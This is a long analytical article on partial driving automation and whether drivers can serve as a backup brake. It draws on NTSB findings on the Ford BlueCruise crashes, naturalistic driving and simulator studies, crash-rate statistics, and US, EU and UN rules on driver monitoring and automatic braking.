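The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in roadworks. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both other drivers died. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

Four things other than complacency could explain why the Ford's driver did nothing:

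- Her estimated blood alcohol at the time was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood test also found cannabis, though it can't show when she had used it.
- She was probably looking at a phone. The monitoring camera photographed her 2 s before impact holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.
- She was travelling 27 mph over the speed limit, which cut the time the Elantra was in view from almost 8 s to about 5 s.
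- Another car may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around the stopped vehicles just before the Ford arrived, and its driver then lost control and hit the barriers.

The last two could have kept even an alert, sober driver from stopping in time. If the Genesis had hidden the Elantra until 3 s before impact, a driver doing 72 mph who needed 2.3 s to stop would have had 0.7 s left to notice the danger and reach the pedal. The NTSB could not establish when the Genesis changed lanes, because the Ford's main BlueCruise recorder kept only 2 s of data from before the crash. The agency concluded that an attentive driver keeping to the speed limit would probably have had time to at least begin avoiding the Elantra, but that conclusion applies less to a driver at the Ford's actual speed.

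The NTSB bases its case for overreliance partly on the position of the driver's phone. When a volunteer in a similar car held a phone in the same place, the monitoring system recorded him as looking at the road. Investigators think the driver likely used her phone in this way to avoid alerts. She had also received one alert for looking away, 26 s before the crash. Both facts are consistent with overreliance, but the investigators could not interview her, examine the phone or find out how well she knew BlueCruise, so they could not tell whether months of smooth driving had made her careless.

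Automation may still have mattered. It steered and held the speed while she held the phone, and it let her set a cruising speed far above the limit. Nobody can say whether without it she would have driven more carefully, crashed sooner or decided not to drive. In the United States, 30 to 32% of road deaths from 2020 to 2023 were in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, and most of those drivers presumably had no automation.

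### What Ford told investigators

Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, which combines radar and a camera, to respond in conditions like these. The system brakes only when it detects a real hazard with high confidence, and darkness, high speed, a stationary target and other vehicles manoeuvring nearby all lower that confidence. Ford said its balance between missed hazards and false braking was consistent with the rest of the industry.

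The Philadelphia data fit this account. The system tracked a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, until 1.8 s before impact. It then registered no vehicle until 0.4 s before impact, when it detected the Elantra with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic braking required a 5. The forward collision warning had a lower threshold, but the system requested it too late to help, even if the alarm sounded.

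Ford's explanation implies that neither driver had any useful backup. According to the owner's manual, the system detects vehicles ahead at speeds up to the car's maximum, but may perform worse at night. An owner could reasonably conclude that the car would probably brake for a stopped vehicle. The NTSB called the information "somewhat conflicting" and found that the conditions in the crashes went beyond any that safety organisations had used to test such systems.

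### When investigators infer complacency

The NTSB has found driver inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance in every partial-automation crash it has investigated. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agency tends to investigate crashes in which automation was on and the driver failed to respond, and it has no comparable set of cases in which drivers using automation braked in time.

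The quality of the evidence also varies. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver had been playing a game on his phone. In some other cases, investigators inferred disengagement because the driver did not respond to an obvious hazard. That inference is risky because, without gaze data, investigators can't tell a driver who isn't watching from one who is watching the hazard and waiting for the car to brake, as on the Volvo track.

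### Where drivers look on ordinary days

Studies of everyday driving avoid this selection because they record what people do when nothing goes wrong. Several studies that the NTSB cites found that drivers handled phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer at a time, under partial automation than when driving manually. This fits the drop Morando and colleagues reported in time spent looking at the road.

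Better automation seems to lead drivers to do more side tasks. A 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues compared two generations of system from the same manufacturer. Drivers did considerably more side tasks with the later one, which could steer for longer without interruption. Complacency theory predicts this increase, and differences between brands can't easily explain it.

Drivers also routinely test what the car will let them do. Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers whose system required hands on the wheel averaged one first warning for letting go every 3.2 miles, or about every three minutes at motorway speed. In an earlier survey of owners of three makes, 12% to 52%, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

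None of this evidence measures braking. Drivers who look away more may choose safer moments to do it, and one study the NTSB cites found that drivers disengage more when they judge the risk to be low. If they judge the risk correctly, the extra time looking away could cause few extra crashes.

The San Antonio crash shows how that judgment can go wrong. Reading a screen feels safest on an open, well-lit motorway with little traffic, but that is also where drivers least expect a stopped car, and at motorway speed Ford's cruise control does not respond to one.

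### Thousands of takeovers that worked

Drivers often take over from the automation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* introduces ADAS-TO, a public collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each takeover is recorded in a 20 s clip centred on the moment the automation switched off. About two thirds involve the manufacturer's own system, and the rest involve openpilot, a driver-assistance program that people can add to their cars.

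Drivers made many of the takeovers to turn or to stop at a red light rather than to avoid danger. The researchers removed these and reviewed the remaining 6,206 by hand. In those, the driver kept to the lane or kept following another vehicle.

In 65.6% of the cases with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off, but the median lead was only 0.08 s. Pressing the brake is usually what turns the system off, so the 65.6% figure mostly reflects how the controls work rather than how vigilant drivers were.

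The danger often grew after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the 5 s after the switch-off than in the 5 s before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 s after the switch-off.

They may still have braked in time, because time to collision can fall even while a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the driver's car is braking than the one ahead, time to collision changes at a rate of −1 + *sb*/*c*². It therefore falls until *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, which is twice the minimum needed to avoid a crash. For example, if the gap is 40 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, a driver who brakes 2 m/s² harder than the car ahead will avoid it with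 15 m to spare, yet time to collision falls for the first second or so. Manual drivers would show the same pattern, and the researchers did not compare the two.

Some of the takeovers were close calls. The researchers also reviewed 749 cases chosen for signs of danger, such as very hard braking. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 40% of those 323, time to collision fell below 2 s after the takeover. In 97 cases, a vehicle plainly visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. These look like the conditions for a silent failure, although the driver noticed the problem and took over.

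ADAS-TO cannot show how often drivers fail to catch a hazard that the car misses. It includes a clip only if the automation switched off, so it has no record of a driver who never looked up and avoided a crash by luck. If the car missed 1,000 hazards and drivers caught 990 of them, the collection would hold 990 clips. If complacency doubled the number that drivers missed, it would hold 980, and the responses in them might look the same.

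The clips are also unsuited to measuring response time because they show the road but not the driver's eyes, and no signal marks when a hazard began. The contributors chose to record and share their driving, and may know the limits of their systems unusually well.

### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

Crash rates include drivers who failed to respond, and they are lower for cars with collision warnings and automatic braking. In a 2017 study cited by the NTSB, Cicchino, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that cars with forward collision warning alone had 27% fewer crashes in which they hit the vehicle in front. For cars that also had automatic braking, the reduction was about 50%. If these systems make drivers complacent, the harm is much smaller than the benefit.

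Cicchino studied crash rates under driving automation in work published in 2024 and 2025. According to the NTSB, the 2024 study compared 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance systems. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, Cicchino found that partial automation did not lower crash rates and concluded that it is a convenience feature.

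The lack of a net safety benefit counts against the claim that partial automation makes driving safer, but it is weaker evidence about complacency. The result would be the same whether automation had no effect on safety or prevented some crashes while inattentive drivers caused about as many others.

Small effects would be hard to detect because the comparison is between cars with and without the system, whether or not it was on. If drivers used it for 10% of their mileage and it raised the risk of a crash by 30% over those miles, the car's overall crash rate would rise by 3%. The cars are also old, so if better steering encourages people to look away more, results from 2017 may understate the problem today, although newer cars may also miss fewer hazards.

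### Why crash counts mislead

Crash rates per mile with automation on and off are hard to compare because drivers use automation mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway. Suppose there are 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on city streets, with or without automation. If manual driving is split equally between the two, its rate is 1.25. If 90% of automated driving is on motorways, its rate is 0.65. Automation then appears to roughly halve the risk, even though it has no effect in this example. Weather and drivers' ages can distort the comparison in the same way.

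Researchers would need mileage by road type to correct for this, but US manufacturers do not have to publish it. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that they report the miles driven with automation on. It closed that recommendation in 2026 after regulators failed to act on it fully.

The crash counts are unreliable. Since July 2021, manufacturers have had to report certain crashes to the regulator, NHTSA, if partial automation was on at any point in the previous 30 s. The rule covers crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian or similar road user was involved. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the total, while nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each.

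Tesla's higher count of reported crashes does not necessarily mean its cars are that much more dangerous, because manufacturers can only report the crashes they know about. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, and 83% of the company's reports came from those transmissions. Ford's data programs did not record whether an airbag had inflated. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

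### Tesla's system in fog

NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's partial automation can detect when poor visibility impairs it. The investigation began in 2024 after crashes in fog and similar conditions in which the system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), did not alert the driver to take over. In March 2026 the agency escalated the investigation, which covers 3.2 million cars (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*). It is now an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall (Associated Press, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). No recall had followed by mid-July 2026.

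If the fault is real, it would cause the system to fail without warning. Fog hides a stopped car from both the driver and the cameras until late, so late braking there would not by itself be a sign of complacency. Investigators would have to show that someone driving manually in the same fog would have slowed down earlier.

A separate NHTSA investigation, begun in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while driving themselves. The Associated Press counts 46 special investigations of Tesla crashes over the past decade, including more than a dozen fatal crashes. These figures can't be converted to a crash rate without mileage data, and they don't distinguish drivers who reacted slowly from those who had no time to react.

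### The Katy crash

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The crash initially appeared to be an extreme case of a driver relying entirely on the car.

Drawing on the car's data, the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirm that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, but also that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. A Tesla executive quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave the speed as 73 mph and said that the driver was still pressing the pedal after the impact.

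The findings do not explain why he pressed it. According to the police report, he was not drunk. The Next Web reports that his phone had searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which might suggest he was impatient with the system. But a medical emergency or a foot on the wrong pedal could also fit the data released so far.

Whatever the reason, this driver overrode the car, whereas a complacent driver does too little. The crash still meets NHTSA's reporting criteria, because automation was on within the previous 30 s and someone died, so anyone who counts such reports as failures of supervision will include it. Only the pedal data distinguish it from a crash like the one in San Antonio. US rules do not require cars to record whether partial automation was on, what alerts it gave or where the driver was looking.

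## Can the driver be relied on as the backup brake?

Regulators allow partial automation on the assumption that the driver will catch whatever the car misses. When the car does not react to a hazard, the driver can brake in time only if all of these hold:

1. The driver is looking at the road.
2. The driver recognises the hazard.
3. The driver realises that the car will not act.
4. There is still enough time to brake.

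Drivers can serve as the backup brake only if they recognise the hazard, realise they must act, and have time to stop. In San Antonio, the driver was mostly looking at a screen, and his glances at the road were probably too short for him to recognise the stopped Honda. On the Volvo test track, many drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. In Philadelphia, another car may have hidden the stopped vehicles until it was too late for anyone to stop at that speed.

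Even if drivers managed each step 90% of the time, having managed the steps before it, they would brake in time in only about 66% of the car's failures. If every driver looked at the road, that would rise to only 73%.

### The time budget at 120 km/h

A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 33.3 m every second. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it must start braking about 69 m from a stationary obstacle, or 2.1 s before it would hit it. A driver who takes 1.5 s to respond, Green's figure for a surprise, must start responding about 120 m away, or 3.6 s before the car would hit the obstacle. If the driver also waits a second to see whether the car will brake, the total rises to 153 m, or 4.6 s.

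These figures assume a dry road and brakes that work instantly. Allowing 0.3 s for the brakes to build up force adds 10 m to the stopping distance. A wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s² adds another 42 m.

Even an attentive driver has little time to spare. In the study by Markkula and colleagues, attentive drivers mostly braked soon after the time to collision fell to about 5 s. A driver who starts responding at 5 s has 1.4 s to spare, but only 0.4 s after hesitating for one second. A driver with no time to spare who hesitates for one second hits the obstacle at 83 km/h.

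Slowing from 120 to 100 km/h cuts the total stopping distance, including the one-second hesitation, by 35 m to 118 m, which helps about as much as removing the hesitation. NTSB investigators recommended that federal guidelines set maximum speeds for partial automation according to what the whole system can handle. The Mach-E's hands-free mode worked up to 80 mph (129 km/h), but its hands-on mode worked up to 113 mph (182 km/h), where the stopping distance on the same assumptions would be about 286 m.

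### The case for a second pair of eyes

Supporters of partial automation argue that a supervised car has two chances to detect a hazard instead of one, and that its driver knows the system's limits. Ford's manual tells owners, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." UN Regulation 171, which sets minimum safety requirements for partial automation in countries that apply it, likewise describes systems that support a driver who must supervise both the system and the surroundings.

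A car supervised by a driver can be less safe than an ordinary driver if the supervising driver misses too many of the car's failures. Suppose ordinary drivers fail to deal with 1 hazard in 10,000, and the car by itself fails with 1 in 1,000. The supervised car is then safer only if its driver catches more than 90% of the car's failures. If the driver catches 70%, the two together miss 3 hazards in 10,000, three times as many as an ordinary driver.

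The numbers are illustrative, but they show why supporters and critics can both have a point. A car that failed to handle only 1 hazard in 10,000 would match the ordinary driver without any help from its own driver, who could therefore be a poor supervisor and still add some safety. The driver has to be an excellent supervisor when the car works well enough for people to relax but still fails too often to drive alone.

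Supporters' reasoning for using the driver as a backup also works best if the car and the driver fail on different hazards. They often fail on the same ones, such as a stopped car in the dark, which is hard for both to recognise.

The strong evidence that a car and a driver together can do better than a driver alone comes from collision warnings and automatic braking. Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles*, cites an IIHS estimate that widespread use of the two could have prevented nearly a million US crashes and over 400,000 injuries in a single year. With these systems, the person drives and the car is the backup. Partial automation reverses the roles, and crash data show no comparable benefit for it.

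### The case against

Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, argues that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. A 2001 study cited in support found that air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they monitored passively than when they controlled the traffic themselves, and the difference was larger in heavy traffic. Driving on a motorway at night is a very different task, so the study is better evidence for the general point than for how drivers behave.

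Homendy applies the argument at home, using adaptive cruise control in a Subaru but avoiding its lane centring because "I will get distracted."

The NTSB also doubts that telling drivers about the system's limits does much good. Drivers revise what they have read as they use the system, and after months without a failure they learn that they can relax on a straight, quiet road. In a survey that the NTSB cites, owners of three makes of car said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed that this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Those owners may know that they are supposed to supervise the system, but they don't think the risk is high.

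The NTSB goes further than its evidence when it states that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either Ford crash, because investigators never established how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise. The San Antonio driver had plenty of experience, but Ford's manual did not state that cruise control would ignore a stationary vehicle at his speed. His crash is therefore poor evidence that drivers disregard clear information about a system's limits.

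### Does watching the driver's eyes help?

Gaze monitoring can shorten the time a driver spends looking away, provided the alert comes early enough. Suppose a driver travelling at 120 km/h looks down when a stopped car is 250 m ahead. An alert after 5 s, as in the Mach-E, comes when the stopped car is 83 m away, which leaves 2.5 s before impact, but the driver needs 3.6 s. An alert after 3 s leaves 4.5 s, which is enough for a driver who doesn't hesitate.

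Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets the limit at 3 s. Its protocol also requires a warning when glances away add up to 10 s within any 30 s. The driver must look at the road for 2 s to reset that count, but the Mach-E's timer restarted at any glance at the road.

These rules might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver would have got his last alert at least 2 s earlier, 10 s or more before impact, but he went back to the screen after Ford's alert and might have done the same after an earlier one. The rule about accumulated glances is meant to catch drivers who keep looking back at the screen. But if he had looked at the road for 2 s before his last long look away, the count would have restarted and might not have reached 10 s until about 1.6 s before impact, too late to stop.

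A determined driver could still get around the European rules. The driver could look away for a total of just under 10 s in several short spells, with brief glances at the road in between, then watch the road for 2 s and repeat the cycle without an alert. This would mean watching the road about a fifth of the time, which is far too little, although it is five times as much as the Mach-E's timer would have accepted.

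Ford designed its system to detect only distraction, so it could not have recognised that the Philadelphia driver was drunk. Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for a rule on technology to stop impaired drivers, which NHTSA missed. In its latest published plan, the agency expected to finish analysing public comments in November 2026 and gave no date for a final rule.

Better cameras would mainly help drivers who are not looking, and would do little for those who see an obstacle and wait.

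### Alerts, hands and training

Escalating alerts work less well once drivers have learned the sequence. Homendy describes a 2024 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that followed drivers as they got used to the safeguards in partially automated cars. The drivers learned when each alert would come and did other things between alerts. An alert may get a new owner's attention, but a few months later the same person may use it only to judge how long they can keep reading.

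Drivers can easily satisfy hands-on-wheel rules without paying attention. In the first fatal US crash with partial automation, in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes he used Tesla's Autopilot. The Mach-E's hands-on mode gives its first visual warning after 15 seconds, and a car at 120 km/h travels 500 m in that time. In the Volvo experiment, a hands-on rule had no detectable benefit even when drivers complied.

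Having drivers do some of the steering may work better than checking that their hands are on the wheel. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that yield to a light touch on the wheel. These systems keep the car centred less precisely in the lane, and drivers stay more engaged because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. The benefit is limited to drivers who keep their hands on the wheel, and manufacturers are moving towards hands-free driving.

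Training has the weakest support. In the Volvo experiment, half an hour of training was not detectably better than a two-page manual. Drivers seem to learn more from experiencing a failure, but no one can safely stage every kind of failure for every owner.

### Brakes that do not need the driver

Automatic emergency braking is the best-supported remedy because it works even if the driver never looks up. Yet the Mach-E let drivers switch it off until they next started the car, and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB recommended that Ford require automatic braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is.

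That change would inconvenience drivers little, but it would not have prevented either crash, because automatic braking was already on in both cars. How well automatic braking works at motorway speed and in the dark matters more.

*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, reports that in preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Drivers also have less time to react at high speed and see less well in low light.

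Braking that starts too late to prevent a crash can still make it survivable. Over a given distance, braking takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. If a car travelling at 120 km/h starts to brake where it could only just have stopped from 100 km/h, it hits the obstacle at about 66 km/h (the square root of 120² − 100²). The NTSB did a similar calculation for San Antonio and got 39 mph (63 km/h), a speed at which serious injury is unlikely.

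The NTSB's figure may be too optimistic for a driver who does nothing. The US standard, FMVSS 127, requires a car to avoid a stopped vehicle without the driver's help only at speeds up to 80 km/h. Using 80 km/h instead of 100 km/h in the calculation gives an impact speed of 89 km/h. Manufacturers can exceed the standard.

### Showing drivers what the car has detected

Some researchers have tried to help drivers realise sooner that the car will not act. Even without an alert, a display could show that the car has not detected the hazard.

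Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator. One group had no extra display. Another saw coloured boxes projected onto the view ahead, around the road users and objects the car had detected. A third saw the path the car planned to take, and a fourth saw both. Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both. Half the drivers drove in daylight and half at night.

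| Compared with no display | Awareness of the situation | Trust in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Higher by 0.61 points (average 5.2) | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | Higher by 16 points (average 46) |
| Both | No significant difference | Higher by 21 points |

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers failed to take over in about 15% of cases. Those who rated their own awareness higher took over more often. Wang and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that the displays helped indirectly, by raising awareness.

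That conclusion needs caution because drivers rated their awareness after each event. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian has good reason to say they knew what was going on. The displays may have improved awareness and so prevented crashes, or avoiding a crash may have raised drivers' awareness ratings.

Drivers who saw the car's planned path trusted the car more, even though it failed repeatedly and they were not significantly better at catching the failures. This is a concern for designers because on ordinary roads, where failures are rare, a green line showing the path could encourage complacency.

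Display boxes around other cars could also mislead drivers. If a Mach-E had shown one around a stopped car at motorway speed, most people would have assumed the Mach-E was going to brake, but its cruise control would not have done so, so a useful display has to show whether the car will act.

Darkness and hidden hazards affected takeovers more than the displays did. Drivers took over about 0.6 s later at night than by day, and about 1.1 s later when the hazard was hidden at first. In Wang and colleagues' data, drivers also rated their awareness lower and took over less often at night, although Wang and colleagues describe them as more vigilant then.

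The results probably overstate how reliable drivers are as backups. Every participant practised one silent failure beforehand and then experienced six more in a single session, so they had good reason to expect failures. To register a takeover, they also only had to turn the wheel by more than 10 degrees or press the brake by more than 10% of its travel. The simulator then paused, so nobody had to complete the manoeuvre.

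### Do drivers who feel in control respond faster?

If the law holds drivers responsible for what a car does, they should be able to control it. Philosophers and engineers call this requirement meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who can answer for them. A driver who has no realistic chance of stopping in time does not have meaningful human control, even if the law holds that driver responsible.

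In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a country road at a fixed 50 km/h. They could steer but had no brake or accelerator. Once in every automated drive, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist.

The researchers compared two ways of dividing the steering. In shared control, the driver and the car always both applied force to the wheel. In traded control, the car steered until the driver pushed against it, then gave way completely. It started steering again after the driver had let go for a second.

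Drivers reacted faster with shared control and kept a longer minimum time to collision. This fits the evidence that people stay more engaged when they have some steering to do. Part of the difference in reaction time may be due to George and colleagues identifying the driver's first response differently in the two modes. This does not affect the result for minimum time to collision.

The researchers also found that slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what they expected. Complacency could explain this, since a driver who feels in control may see less need to watch closely. But drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster with shared steering, which doesn't fit that explanation. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late correction has to be larger, and a larger correction makes drivers feel more in control.

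This result may also be due to chance. The researchers tested 15 expected links between drivers' ratings and their behaviour, and a result this strong would turn up among 15 unrelated measures about one time in five. The only link they confirmed was that drivers felt the car understood them less when they and the car pushed the wheel in opposite directions.

The experiment provides little evidence about braking, and participants knew that the automation might cause a collision. But it does give a reason not to rely on drivers' own reports. A manufacturer could make a car feel more controllable without making its driver respond faster, so a survey showing that owners are satisfied cannot establish that they are good backups.

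### What the rules require

As of early December 2026, Europe regulates how cars monitor their drivers more strictly than the United States does. The main rules and tests are these:

| Rule or test | What it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127 (US) | Collision warning and automatic braking | Applies from September 2029; NHTSA proposes September 2031 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Partial automation supervised by the driver | In force since 2024, amended since |
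| EU distraction warning | Gaze monitoring, with or without automation | New models since 2024, all new vehicles since July 2026 |
| Euro NCAP | Driver monitoring, cruise control and automatic braking | Current protocols from October 2025 |
| IIHS | Safeguards in partial automation; automatic braking | Safeguards from March 2024; faster braking tests from April 2025 |

UN Regulation 171 took effect in 2024 (United Nations, 2024). Countries have since relaxed some of its limits with an amendment that lets cars start manoeuvres themselves and skip requests to put hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, also summarises a March 2026 draft that would change how cars detect a disengaged driver and when they may allow hands-off driving on motorway-like roads (*UN R171*, 2026).

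A UN working party also sent a larger set of amendments for a vote in June 2026. Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring in it but objected that more hands-off driving could bring these systems too close to automated ones, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs. The less a driver has to do, the more the car resembles one that needs no supervision, even though the driver must still supervise it.

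Rules for fully automated cars do not rely on the driver as the backup brake. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the UN adopted its first global regulations for these cars on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers must test the cars rigorously, submit their safety management to audits and keep monitoring the cars in use.

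Euro NCAP and IIHS cannot ban a car, but their ratings influence what manufacturers build. Euro NCAP tests whether cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h, which could expose a limit like Ford's. IIHS has raised the top speed in its automatic braking tests from 25 to 43 mph (69 km/h), still far below motorway speed. It also rates safeguards, for instance by testing whether the system mistakes a weight on the steering wheel for a driver's hands. IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise well compared with rival systems, so a good rating does not guarantee that the driver will be ready.

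The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring and no federal guidelines for designing partial automation. The NTSB recommended both in March 2026, but it cannot require them.

FMVSS 127 is the main US rule that would reduce the need for a human backup. IIHS reports that nearly all new vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, so the standard matters mostly because it sets how well that braking must perform. In November 2024, NHTSA amended the rule to clarify the warning signals and correct a test, and rejected petitioners' other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). A court challenge is on hold, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts its proposed change, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

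Under the proposal, small manufacturers would have until September 2032, a year longer than major ones. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA says the technology has progressed less than expected and asks for data on false braking and the danger it causes. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that Perez quotes, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

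Both sides have a reasonable argument. Brakes that come on for no reason can cause crashes, and few drivers manage to override them. But if the technology does not yet reliably handle a stopped car on a dark motorway, that is also a reason to limit how fast partial automation may drive there, which the proposal would not do.
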